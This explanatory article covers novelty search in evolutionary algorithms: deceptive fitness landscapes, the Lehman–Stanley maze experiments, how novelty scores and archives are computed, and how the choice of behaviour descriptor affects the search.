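# Novelty search and surprise search: evolutionary algorithms that reward new or unexpected behaviour

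## Why rewarding progress toward a goal can fail

Novelty search and surprise search are evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, select some as parents, and vary them to make new candidates. Most evolutionary algorithms select the candidates that come closest to solving the task. Novelty search selects candidates whose behaviour differs from what the search has already produced, and surprise search selects candidates whose behaviour differs from what one would expect based on recent generations. Both are forms of divergent search, which rewards candidates for differing from others, regardless of how well they do the task. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, introduced novelty search in 2008. Daniele Gravina, Antonios Liapis and Georgios Yannakakis introduced surprise search in 2016.

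Ordinary evolutionary search rewards progress toward a goal, which can fail. The case for rewarding new or unexpected behaviour instead starts from this weakness, even though doing so sounds like a poor way to solve a problem.

### One pass through an evolutionary algorithm

*What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes the simplest form of genetic algorithm, which works on strings of 0s and 1s. The program generates a population of random strings and gives each one a fitness score. It makes several copies of the fitter strings and discards the weaker ones. It then varies the copies through mutation, which flips single bits, and crossover, which swaps stretches of string between two parents. The program scores this new generation and repeats the cycle.

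In objective-based search, a candidate's fitness measures its success at the task. For a task such as steering a robot, fitness cannot be calculated from a formula, so the program has to run each candidate and measure how well it does. Each such trial is called an evaluation. Evaluations usually take up most of the computing time, so researchers count them to measure how much computation a search uses.

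A genome is the string that mutation and crossover alter, and a candidate's behaviour is what it does when it runs. Different genomes can produce the same behaviour. For example, a neural network is a web of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. If it has three units in its middle layer, a genome can list them in any of 3! = 6 orders. Stanley and Miikkulainen point out in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* that the order doesn't change what the network computes, so all six genomes produce the same behaviour. Robots with quite different networks can also end up jammed in the same corner. Mutation and crossover act on genomes, but novelty search and surprise search both compare behaviours.

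### Deception and stepping stones

The computer scientist David Goldberg brought the word "deception" into the field in 1987, with a narrower meaning than it has in work on novelty search. His definition rests on the building blocks hypothesis. On this account a genetic algorithm first finds short fragments (a few fixed bits, with the rest left free) that do well on average, and then joins them through crossover into longer ones. A problem is deceptive when the fragments with the best averages belong to the wrong answer. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, reproduces a three-bit example that Goldberg devised:

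| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best string in this example is 111, but the four strings that begin with 0 score 19 on average, and the four that begin with 1 score 11. Strings with 0 in the middle average 17, compared with 13 for those with 1, and for the last position the averages are 16 and 14. Pairs of bits are misleading too, since strings that begin with 00 average 27 and strings that begin with 11 average 15. Every comparison of single bits or pairs points to 000, which differs from the best string in every bit. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, note that whenever a fully deceptive function has a single best string, the string that draws the search away must be its bit-by-bit complement.

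Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" more loosely. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) defines a deceptive problem as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), a chapter from the same year, gives a more concrete definition, in which following improvements in the task score leads to local optima, candidates that beat all their near variants but fall short of the goal. Neither definition involves building blocks or crossover. The three-bit problem still counts as deceptive, because any route from 000 to 111 that flips one bit at a time has to pass through a string that scores 0.

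The looser definition, which calls a problem deceptive if a sensible algorithm fails on it, suits robots and neural networks, where nobody can tabulate the fragments. But it attributes every failure to deception, and Forrest and Mitchell had already shown that genetic algorithms fail for other reasons. They studied a family of functions on which a genetic algorithm did worse than plain hill climbing, mainly because the terms of each function overlapped and constrained one another, and the short fragments carried no information, misleading or otherwise. They also observed that deception depends on how a problem is encoded, so a different encoding could in principle remove it. Lehman and Stanley grant that encoding, parameters and search operators all matter, and they blame the task score only where those are reasonable. It is safer to define deception as a rising task score leading away from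 the solution, because one can check whether that is true of a given problem.

An everyday example is the finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious move, but it doesn't free them. The solution is to push them together first, which seems to make matters worse. If attempts were scored by how far apart the fingers had moved, this necessary step would rank last.

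A stepping stone is a candidate from which a solution can later be reached, whatever its own task score. It may look nothing like the goal. Lehman and Stanley note that humans bear little resemblance to their flatworm ancestors. They also draw on Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by repeatedly choosing among variants of computer-generated images. Visitors have bred recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of those pictures mostly did not resemble them, and people had kept the ancestors for other reasons. Visitors who set out to breed a particular kind of image often failed. Brian Woolley and Stanley later set finished Picbreeder images as targets for the same algorithm and encoding, and it could not effectively evolve them again. This is good evidence that a fixed target can hinder the search, but weaker evidence for replacing it with novelty,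 because Picbreeder's visitors selected images according to their own tastes.

### The maze

Most later experiments on novelty search and surprise search use the same type of test problem, a maze whose map shows the deception. The problem comes from *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008), the paper that introduced novelty search. A simulated robot starts at one point in a two-dimensional maze and has 400 time steps to reach another. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions. Four more sensors indicate the direction of the goal. Each covers one slice of the area around the robot and switches on when the goal lies in that slice. The robot has two outputs, one to turn and one to drive. It solves the maze if it finishes within five units of the goal.

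The algorithm searches for a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements well enough to get the robot through. The robot has no map, and the program does not plan a route.

Lehman and Stanley evolved that network with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen had published in 2002. NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units, so every input connects directly to the outputs. Mutation can change a connection's weight, connect two unconnected units, or add a unit. To add a unit, NEAT switches off an existing connection and puts the new unit in its place. The connection into the new unit has a weight of 1 and the connection out of it has the old weight, which keeps the network's behaviour nearly the same at first. Each new gene also gets a serial number, which crossover uses to line up corresponding parts of networks of different sizes.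 Because networks start small and grow, the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. The maze experiments used a population of 250 networks and up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

Objective-based search needs a task score, and the obvious one is closeness to the goal at the end of the trial:

f = b − d

The score is b − d, where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal and b is a constant, set to 300, that keeps the score positive. In an empty room this score would be an excellent guide, because every step toward the goal raises it, but walls can make it misleading. Suppose one robot drives straight at the goal and stops in a dead end 40 units short, with only a wall in between. It scores 260. Another robot follows the winding corridor that leads to the goal and runs out of time 120 units away, scoring 180. Selection favours the robot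 in the dead end. Its offspring are slight variants of it, and any that back out toward the corridor end farther from the goal and score less than their parent. The population therefore gathers in the dead end, although the robot that scored 180 was the stepping stone to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley drew two maps. The medium map has dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal. To score higher than it would in a dead end, a robot must get part of the way along the right route, which is harder and requires weaving, but it doesn't have to finish the route. On the hard map, the search has to pass through regions of much lower fitness before it finds the goal, and objective-based search hardly ever solves this map.

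Both maps have long been used as benchmarks. Sarti et al., for example, use them to chart how NEAT moves through the maze under novelty, objective and random search. The maps are appealing because it is easy to plot where the robots finished. But Lehman and Stanley designed them to be deceptive, so although they demonstrate how a task score can trap a search, we can't use them to estimate how often that happens in problems that weren't designed to be deceptive.

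### Why the older remedies still depend on the task score

Researchers knew long before 2008 that populations get stuck, and they had ways to keep them varied. In 1987, Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed fitness sharing, which makes similar candidates split their reward so that crowded regions become less attractive. NEAT includes a version of this. It sorts networks into species by genome similarity, which gives a newly added unit or connection time to prove useful before it has to compete with the whole population.

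NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, then allots offspring to each species in proportion to the sum of these values, which equals the species' average fitness. A species therefore gains nothing from being large, but in the maze a species that averages 260 in the dead end still gets more offspring than one that averages 180 in the corridor. In their 2002 experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen also barred a species from reproducing if its best fitness had not improved for 15 generations. This rule can remove a species stuck in a dead end, but it can just as easily remove one on a slow detour, because it depends only on the task score. NEAT also separates species by their genomes, so two species with very different wiring can sit in the same dead end and count as diversity.

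Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg came closer to novelty search with their fitness uniform selection scheme, which rewards candidates for having unusual fitness values, whether high or low. Lehman and Stanley describe it as a search for novel fitness scores. The scheme removes the direct pressure to improve, but it still compares candidates only by their task score. In the maze, it cannot distinguish between robots that finish at the same distance from the goal, even if they are on opposite sides of a wall.

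A different remedy is to lead the population to the goal through a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley mention simulated two-legged walkers that trainers first suspend from a string. Without the string, the walkers fall over on every attempt, so the task score cannot reflect any improvement in how their legs swing. This approach can work well, but it requires someone who knows the intermediate tasks in advance, can write a task score for each stage and can decide when to move on. People usually lack that knowledge when the goal is ambitious.

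These remedies can still be useful. Yang joined ten copies of Goldberg's three-bit problem and added a mutation that simultaneously flips the bits on which most of the population agrees. At one common mutation rate, the altered algorithm found the best string in 81 of 100 runs, against 5 for the ordinary one. The mutation works because the trap in this kind of problem is the complement of the best string, so flipping every bit of the trap produces the best string. For a robot stuck in a dead end, however, nobody knows which change to its network would send it round the wall. Lehman and Stanley accept that the older methods help on some problems, but argue that a method relying only on the task score may have nothing to guide it once that score is sufficiently misleading or uninformative.

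### Dropping the score

In 2008, Lehman and Stanley proposed removing the task score from selection. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, so that it can stop when one does, but a robot's distance from the goal doesn't affect whether it becomes a parent. The program instead selects robots for novelty, which is roughly how far their behaviour lies from the most similar behaviours the search has seen. A robot that runs into a wall where no robot has ended up before earns a reward, whether or not that wall is near the goal. Lehman and Stanley argued that once the search has used up the easy ways of hitting walls, a robot can only do something new by steering around them, and eventually one will do something new by reaching the goal.

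The idea came as much from artificial life as from engineering. Artificial life researchers build simulated worlds, hoping for open-ended evolution, the seemingly endless invention found in nature. In the ecologist Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs compete for the resources of a virtual computer. Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld contains simple creatures that forage and flock. These worlds had no goal beyond survival and reproduction. They produced parasites, immunity to parasites and other things nobody had programmed in, but then new things appeared more slowly. A later world, Alastair Channon's Geb, passed a statistical test for open-endedness, but its diversity did not come near nature's. Many in the field concluded that the worlds needed more lifelike detail.

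Lehman and Stanley instead started from a remark by Russell Standish, another artificial-life researcher, that open-endedness comes down to the conditions under which an evolving system keeps producing novel forms. They concluded that if novel forms are what matters, a program can reward them directly, in a maze as well as in an artificial world. They drew support from an argument, which they acknowledged was controversial, made by biologists such as Michael Lynch and by the artificial-life researcher Thomas Miconi. These researchers argued that natural selection does not account for all of the growth in complexity over evolutionary time, and may hold it back by removing whatever is currently less fit. Lehman and Stanley also conceded that they were changing the usual meaning of open-endedness. Most of their colleagues meant a continuing supply of adaptations, traits useful to the organisms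 that have them, whereas novelty search requires only that a behaviour be new.

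## How novelty search scores and selects agents

Novelty search selects robots by how new their behaviour is, which Lehman and Stanley calculate from the distances between behaviours. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm can stay the same. In the maze experiments, NEAT ran with the same settings whether the score measured novelty or closeness to the goal.

### One generation, step by step

The program first runs a robot with each network in the population. When the robot's time is up, the program records a behaviour descriptor, the numbers that describe what the robot did. Lehman and Stanley used only the final position, (x, y), a choice that strongly affects where the search goes. The behaviour space is the set of all possible descriptors, with a distance defined between them. For final positions, this space is the floor of the maze.

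Next, the program compares each robot with the rest of the population and with the archive, a stored sample of behaviours from earlier in the run. It finds the k nearest points, where k is a whole number that the experimenter chooses, and averages their distances. This average is the novelty score:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here x is the robot, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, and dist is the distance between their descriptors. A high score means the robot finished in a sparse part of the behaviour space. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.

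Both of their papers start the sum at i = 0, which taken literally means adding k + 1 distances and dividing by k. The extra term makes no difference if the zeroth neighbour is the robot itself, at distance 0. Later work usually starts the sum at 1, as Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) do in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*.

The program then picks the highest-scoring robots as parents, varies their networks to make new candidates, and adds some robots to the archive. Lehman and Stanley used a version of NEAT that scores robots the same way but replaces one network at a time, so their 250,000 evaluations correspond to 1,000 generations of 250.

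The formula has hardly changed since. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), which uses novelty search to generate varied test problems for optimisers, averages over the same two groups, the population and the archive. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) compares candidates with the archive alone. A weakness of that version is that if ten robots reach the same new spot in one generation, all ten get full credit for it. Jean-Baptiste Mouret tried both versions on the maze in 2009 and, as Lehman and Stanley report, got better results by including the population.

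### An example with four robots

Suppose that four robots finish at the positions below, the archive is empty and k = 2. The goal is at (1.2, 0).

| Robot | Final position | Two nearest neighbours | Novelty score | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | B at 1.00, C at 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| B | (1, 0) | A at 1.00, C at 1.41 | 1.21 | 0.20 |
| C | (0, 1) | A at 1.00, B at 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
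| D | (5, 5) | B at 6.40, C at 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.28 |

Objective-based search would choose B, the robot nearest the goal, while novelty search chooses D, the farthest. D is a bad choice if nothing stands between B and the goal, but it is the stepping stone if there is a wall at x = 1.1 and the only way round it passes through (5, 5). The novelty score does not distinguish between these cases.

The value of k can change the ranking. With k = 3, every robot's score includes its distance from all the others, and A rises to 3.02 while B and C get 2.94. A scores higher, despite being in the most crowded spot, because it is slightly farther from D than B and C are.

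The distance measure can also affect how robots rank. Lehman and Stanley used straight-line distance in 2008 and squared distance in 2011. Squaring gives more weight to farther neighbours, which can change the ranking, although it doesn't for these four robots. For example, a robot with neighbours at distances 1 and 5 has a lower average distance than one with both neighbours at 3.5 (3 against 3.5), but a higher average squared distance (13 against 12.25).

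### Why the same behaviour loses its score

A robot that finishes 0.2 units from the goal gets the same task score in every generation, but its novelty score depends on where other robots have been. Suppose D enters the archive and two of its offspring finish at (5, 6) and (6, 5). If another robot now finishes at (5, 5), its nearest neighbours are the archived D, at distance 0, and one of the offspring, at distance 1. It scores 0.50, although D scored 6.40 at the same position. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) relies on this effect in groups of robots. Behaviours that score highly early on become less novel later, so the algorithm has to try new genomes.

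Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* that changing one stored behaviour can shift a novelty score by at most W/k, where W is the greatest distance between any two points in the behaviour space and k is the number of nearest neighbours used to compute the score. If W is 300 and k is 15, the score can shift by at most 20. A larger k makes scores steadier, but if the space is unbounded, there is no limit on the shift.

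Such jumps cause trouble for optimisers that adjust themselves as they go, such as CMA-ES. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps reshaping that distribution toward those that ranked well. If the rankings change too quickly, it adapts to rankings that are already out of date. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the novelty score with a smoother estimate of density, or crowding, made by placing a small bump on every stored behaviour and adding up the bumps' heights. They also proved that if k is large enough to include every stored behaviour, ranking by novelty gives the same order as ranking by low density with triangular bumps.

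Search using the smoother score reached more of the behaviour space than novelty search did in all four test problems. However, the novelty search in these tests ran on CMA-ES, which is especially sensitive to shifting scores, so the result is weaker evidence about novelty search with an ordinary genetic algorithm or NEAT.

### Why it is neither a random walk nor a list of every network

Novelty search has no goal, but it differs from a random walk because a robot's behaviour affects whether it becomes a parent. Novelty search ranks D first, whereas a random walk would give it one chance in four of being chosen. When Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with random scores, it did much worse than novelty search.

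Mutation and crossover change a robot's network at random, because nobody knows in advance which changes will send the robot somewhere new. Selection then favours the changes that led to sparse areas.

Novelty search has to cover the floor of the maze, which is much smaller than the set of possible networks. Trying every network would never finish, since NEAT can keep adding units and connections, but a great many networks send the robot to the same place. Once several robots have finished in a corner, another network that ends up there takes one evaluation and gets a low score, so the search is unlikely to build on it.

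Lehman and Stanley add that the search moves from simple behaviours to complicated ones, because NEAT starts with small networks. Their argument depends on the task limiting what a robot can do, as walls and physics do in their experiments.

The program has to check separately whether a robot has reached the goal, so that it can stop, because the novelty score doesn't measure this. A robot that solves the maze counts as novel only if few others have ended up near the same spot, so without this check the search could discard it and continue.

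### Which behaviours enter the archive

The archive records some past behaviours so that agents score less for returning to them after the population has moved elsewhere. In the four-robot example, suppose that A, B and C have died out and that only D entered the archive. The population now sits around (5, 5). A robot that returns to (0, 0) has its nearest neighbours at distances 7.07 and 7.81, so it scores 7.44, more than D scored for leaving that area. The population could move back and forth between the same two areas and earn high scores each time. If A and B had been in the archive, the returning robot would have scored only 0.50.

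The original rule adds a robot to the archive if its novelty score is above a threshold. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley started the threshold at 3.0, which would have admitted D and left out the other three. The program then adjusted the threshold to keep the archive growing at a steady rate, lowering it by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and raising it by 20% if more than four robots entered in that time. Every robot also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score, which would add about 250 robots over a full run.

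*General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) points out that these adjustment rules are an often overlooked problem, since they control how fast the archive grows. A larger archive captures finer differences between behaviours but slows scoring.

Some rules for adding behaviours to the archive are simpler. Antonios Liapis, Georgios Yannakakis and Julian Togelius added a fixed number of the most novel candidates in each generation. In a 2010 paper, Lehman and Stanley dropped the novelty requirement and gave every candidate the same small chance of entering. According to Gomes and colleagues, Lehman and Stanley argued that an archive of only highly novel behaviours may penalise areas that deserve more exploration. For example, if D enters the archive as soon as it reaches a new area, it lowers the scores of any robots that follow it there. A random archive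 is less likely to record the first arrival, and it fills up mostly with behaviours from places where the search has spent a lot of time.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) uses a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) instead of a numerical rule to judge novelty. The model writes strategies for a competitive game. For each new strategy, the program retrieves the most similar ones from the archive, and the model judges whether the new one is really different. This helps where distance is a poor guide to whether two strategies differ, but the quality of the archive then depends on the model's judgement.

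### How large the archive has to be

Scoring takes longer as the archive grows. With a population of 250 and 10,000 stored behaviours, a program that compares every agent with every stored behaviour calculates about 2.5 million distances per generation. Running the robots usually takes longer than this, but Lehman and Stanley wanted to know whether the search needed the whole archive. In 2011 they capped it at 250 behaviours, the same size as the population. Once it was full, each new entry replaced the oldest.

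All 40 runs with the capped archive solved the hard map, after 38,324 evaluations on average. This was not significantly different from the results with an unlimited archive. Lehman and Stanley suggested that discarding old behaviours may do little harm if the current population can no longer get back to them. However, the runs varied so much (the standard deviation was 42,229 evaluations) that the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate slowdown. The maze is also small and enclosed, so 250 points can cover it fairly well.

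*Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) constructs a problem where small archives fail. The behaviour space is a spiral, and mutation moves candidates along the curve. Two things push the population outward. Novelty is a straight-line distance, so candidates on the tightly wound inner turns seem close together even when they are far apart along the curve. Mutations also tend to carry candidates farther out than in. Without an archive, the population of 30 stayed near the outer edge.

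With an unlimited archive, stored behaviours built up on the outer turns of the spiral and lowered the novelty scores there, so the population moved back toward the centre. It then swung out and back, less widely over time, until it had covered the spiral. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 behaviours were too small to make the population turn back, and the search succeeded reliably only with more than 1,000 stored behaviours.

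On the spiral, the archive helped by sending the search back to places it had left too early, which complicates the usual explanation that an archive stops the search from going back. Salehi and colleagues argue that returning is often useful because some behaviours depend on a rare mutation, and the search may need to visit the same area many times before that mutation occurs. The figure of 1,000 can't be assumed to apply to other problems, because a spiral has only one route between any two points and most behaviour spaces have many. But the success of the 250-behaviour archive in one maze doesn't show that a small archive is generally safe.

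If the archive has a size limit, the program needs a rule for what to remove. Overwriting the oldest entry can delete the only record of a remote area. *MGPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for finding structurally varied proteins, removes the most crowded entry instead. If the archive held all four robots from the example, this rule would remove A and keep D.

### Comparing values of k and archive rules

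For years most researchers copied k = 15 and the threshold archive from the first paper without testing either. Gomes and colleagues tested them on six mazes. Some were deceptive, others consisted mostly of areas irrelevant to the route, and one had an opening through which robots could leave. The team tried six values of k, from 1 to 199, with no archive, with an archive that gained the six most novel robots in each generation, and with one that gained six at random. They ran each combination 180 times, 30 on each maze, with a population of 200. They counted how many runs reached the goal and measured how evenly the robots had spread over 100 equal regions.

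Fifteen turned out to be a sensible choice. With every kind of archive, it either gave the highest success rate or was not significantly different from the value that did. The range of good values varied, however:

| Archive | Values of k with the best success rates |
|---|---|
| Six most novel robots per generation | 15 to 100 |
| Six random robots per generation | 5 to 100 |
| None | 5 to 15 |

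Without an archive, performance fell sharply as k increased, and comparing each robot with the whole population (k = 199) gave the worst results. This is probably because a large k rewards robots for being far from the average, even when they are in a crowd. If 100 robots were jammed in one corner and 100 in the opposite corner, they would all score zero with k = 5. With k = 199, they would all score about half the distance between the corners, and nothing would encourage them to spread into the space between.

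The random archive did best overall. It explored more evenly than the archive of most novel robots at every value of k, and its results depended less on the choice of k. This supports the change that Lehman and Stanley had made in 2010 without publishing a comparison. The number of robots added to the archive per generation did not significantly affect the success rate. With k = 5 and no archive, the success rate was not significantly different from the best rate with either kind of archive, so a search may not need an archive to reach the goal of a maze. An archive still helps if the aim is to explore evenly.

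The study also compared NEAT with a simple genetic algorithm that evolved only the weights of a fixed network. With both, higher mutation rates made exploration less even, though one might expect more mutation to help a search for new behaviour. Gomes and colleagues suggest that low rates let the search refine its current behaviours, while the changing novelty scores keep it from settling in one place. At its best mutation rate, the simple algorithm did about as well as NEAT, so novelty search doesn't depend on growing the networks as NEAT does.

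All of this evidence comes from mazes with a two-number descriptor, and the published success rates are averages over the six maps. Gomes and colleagues present their findings as guidelines and accept that the best settings may depend on the task. A random archive with k = 15 is a reasonable place to start.

### Scoring novelty without neighbours

Gomes and colleagues could leave their archives unlimited because they used KD-trees, which divide space into regions so that a search for neighbours can skip the distant ones. Large archives therefore added almost no computation. Long descriptors are harder to handle because, as the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest points are often almost equally far away, which makes "nearest neighbour" much less meaningful.

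Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, proposed a method that uses neither neighbours nor an archive. BR-NS stands for Behavior Recognition based Novelty Search. It feeds each behaviour descriptor into two neural networks, each of which turns it into another list of numbers, called an embedding. The first network has random weights that never change. The second learns to copy the first network's output. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two embeddings:

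M(b) = ‖ξ*(b) − ξ₁(b)‖²

Here b is the behaviour descriptor, ξ* is the fixed network and ξ₁ is the one that learns. In each generation, the program scores the new robots, keeps the most novel robots from among parents and offspring, trains the second network on the new behaviours, and then discards those behaviours. The error is small for familiar behaviours, because the second network has already learned to match the first on them, and should be large for unfamiliar ones. Only the second network's weights store information about past behaviours, so the computation needed for scoring doesn't grow as the run goes on.

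BR-NS eventually reached every part of a deceptive maze, slightly more slowly than novelty search with an archive of up to 10,000 behaviours. Ordinary novelty search spread outward from where it had been, but BR-NS tended to jump from place to place because positions close together in the maze can have very different embeddings.

The harder test used a simulated four-legged "ant" in a large maze. The descriptor was 16 positions along the ant's path, stored as 32 numbers, and selection also gave some credit for reaching three marked areas. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 behaviours, old behaviours lost novelty and then regained it as the archive discarded them, though larger archives reduced this problem. BR-NS scores fluctuated as the second network trained, but old behaviours became novel again less often than they did with the archives.

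Scoring a generation with BR-NS took about as long as with an archive of 2,000 behaviours, and about a quarter as long as with 6,000. But the 6,000-behaviour archive achieved slightly higher coverage, and Salehi and colleagues ran each version only three times because the ant simulations required so much computation. Faster scoring does not speed up the simulations, so BR-NS saves the most time on tasks where trials are quick and the archive would otherwise have to be very large.

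## Deciding which differences in behaviour count

Novelty search doesn't need a task score, but someone still has to choose the behaviour descriptor, and that choice depends on knowledge of the task. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot finished, because the task is to reach a particular place by any route. If they had counted left turns instead, the algorithm would still have run, but it would have rewarded robots for spinning on the spot at different speeds, even if they never left the start. They write that a measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", just as a fitness function must.

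### What the designer has to know

*Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021), a theoretical paper on how learning programs explore, argues against this advice. If practitioners fit the descriptor to each problem by hand, their beliefs affect what the search explores, how varied its results are and how well the final agent performs. When such a search succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the success is due to the algorithm or to the person who set it up.

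Lehman and Stanley had already pointed out in 2011 that a robot's final position contains no information about where the goal is. Moving the goal would change the task scores for a given set of final positions, but not the novelty scores. They also consider their comparison with objective-based search fair, because both scores use only the robot's final position.

So the descriptor doesn't tell the search where to go, but someone who didn't know the task was to reach a place would have had no particular reason to record places. In their other main experiment, with a simulated two-legged walker, Lehman and Stanley recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second for 15 seconds, because walking depends on a pattern over time and two different gaits can end at the same spot.

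Still, designing a descriptor takes less knowledge than designing a good task score. To use the walker's second-by-second positions in a task score, Lehman and Stanley would have had to decide which style of walking was better. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that the designer must know which features of behaviour affect fitness, but not how they affect it. In the maze, the designer must know that position matters, but not that the right route leads away from the goal at first. This saves a lot of work on deceptive problems, where people usually don't know how the features affect fitness.

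### Three tests on the hard maze

Lehman and Stanley tested how much the descriptor matters by changing it and rerunning novelty search on the hard map, 40 times for each version.

Lehman and Stanley first tried a longer descriptor. The program recorded the robot's position at regular intervals during the trial, up to 200 times, which gave a descriptor of up to 400 numbers. The search still found the goal consistently, with no significant slowdown, despite the much larger number of possible behaviours. If each coordinate could take only ten values, there would be 100 possible final positions but 10⁴⁰⁰ possible descriptors of 400 numbers, and the search could spend forever finding new routes to the same corner. Lehman and Stanley attribute the result to NEAT's tendency to find simple behaviours first, since erratic routes usually take a large network to produce.

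They then made the descriptor less precise by laying a grid over the maze and replacing each robot's final position with the centre of its square, so that all robots in one square looked identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to about 17 million by 17 million, roughly the precision of the original numbers. If a run hadn't solved the maze after 500,000 evaluations, they restarted it and kept counting, but this happened in only 4 of the 960 runs. Precision made little difference except with the two coarsest grids. The four-by-four grid did worst, averaging 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with exact positions. Even so, a search that could distinguish only 16 behaviours still solved a maze that objective-based search hardly ever solves.

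In the last test, the descriptor was the task score itself, so the program rewarded robots for finishing at a new distance from the goal, whether nearer or farther. This version solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley compare that with 4 of 40 for objective-based search, although their main results give 3 of 40. Either way, this version did better than objective-based search, but the improvement was small compared with that of the grids.

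Distance from the goal can take far more values than a four-by-four grid has squares, but it did worse because it treats robots that finished far apart as the same. A grid square groups only robots that finished close together, and robots in distant squares still count as very different. The task score depends only on distance from the goal, so it is the same for every robot on a circle around the goal. Suppose one robot finishes in a useless corner 120 units from the goal, and a later robot finishes 120 units away on the opposite side, in the corridor that leads to the goal. Their positions are 240 units apart, but their task scores are identical. The robot in the corridor is the stepping stone, but it earns nothing for novelty because the robot in the corner already had the same score.

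Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours harms the search when it hides stepping stones. They expect merging to help when it removes differences that are irrelevant to the goal, because the search then wastes no time on them. This explains their three results well, but it is hard to apply in advance because designers usually don't know which behaviours are stepping stones before they run the search.

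### When two genomes should look alike

Kistemaker and Whiteson noted that Lehman and Stanley had never precisely defined a stepping stone. They proposed judging a genome by what its descendants are likely to achieve, which they call its descendant fitness probability.

The calculation starts with the chance that genome x has genome y as a descendant after K generations:

D(x, y, 0) = 1 if x = y, and 0 otherwise

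D(x, y, K) = Σ D(x, z, K − 1) · Pr(z → y), summed over all genomes z

Here Pr(z → y) is the probability that mutating z produces y. Adding up D(x, y, K) over all genomes y with fitness f gives the probability that x has a descendant with that fitness after K generations. Two genomes have the same prospects if these probabilities match for every f and every K. The definition leaves out crossover because crossover would make a genome's prospects depend on the rest of the population and change from one generation to the next.

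Any two genomes either have the same descriptor or not, and either have the same prospects or not. That gives four cases:

| | Different descriptors | Same descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| **Same prospects** | The search explores both, which is redundant | The search treats them as one, which saves effort |
| **Different prospects** | The search can tell them apart, at the cost of a larger behaviour space | The behaviour space shrinks, but the search may overlook the better one |

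A genome's prospects depend on the task and the mutation operator, so changing the descriptor can only move a pair of genomes to another column in the same row of the table. For pairs in the top row, Kistemaker and Whiteson predicted that giving both genomes the same descriptor reduces the expected number of evaluations. For pairs in the bottom row, they predicted that it can help only if the two genomes previously had very different descriptors and their prospects are similar. If their descriptors were already close, the search was already treating them as near-duplicates, so the change would make little difference.

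They tested this on an artificial problem simple enough to work out the likely outcomes. A genome is a point on a 100-by-100 grid, and the descriptor is the point itself. Every run starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (99, 99). A mutation moves each coordinate by at most three squares. They used a simple genetic algorithm and ran each version 70 times, for up to two million evaluations.

They first added three points to the genome that had no effect on fitness. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of the 70 runs failed. When it included only the point that affected fitness, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. People had expected this waste from Lehman and Stanley's 400-number descriptor. It appeared here because the extra points moved independently of the original one.

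The grid is also redundant because it is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so points such as (20, 70) and (70, 20) offer the same chance of reaching the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson folded the grid along that diagonal, giving each such pair the same descriptor, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. When they folded it along the other diagonal instead, the behaviour space was the same size, but only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded. That fold gives the goal at (99, 99) the same descriptor as the start at (0, 0), so a genome approaching the goal looks like one that has barely moved. A smaller behaviour space therefore isn't enough to speed up a search.

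The tests of the other hypothesis help to explain Lehman and Stanley's grids. Kistemaker and Whiteson merged neighbouring points into square blocks, which never made the search faster and made it slower only when the blocks were wider than a mutation could reach. With mutations of up to three squares, performance fell when the blocks grew from two squares wide to five. With mutations of up to 12, it did not fall until the blocks grew from 10 to 20. The search moves at random inside a block because every point there looks the same, but this matters little if a single mutation can take it outside the block. Lehman and Stanley's search probably still worked with such large squares because a small change to a network can send the robot to a quite different part of the maze.

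They also tried a smaller grid with a wall in it, so that points on opposite sides of the diagonal no longer had identical prospects. Folding only the part beyond the wall, where prospects were still similar, cut the number of evaluations by more than half. Folding the rest seemed to make the results slightly worse, as they had predicted, but the runs varied too much for the difference to be significant.

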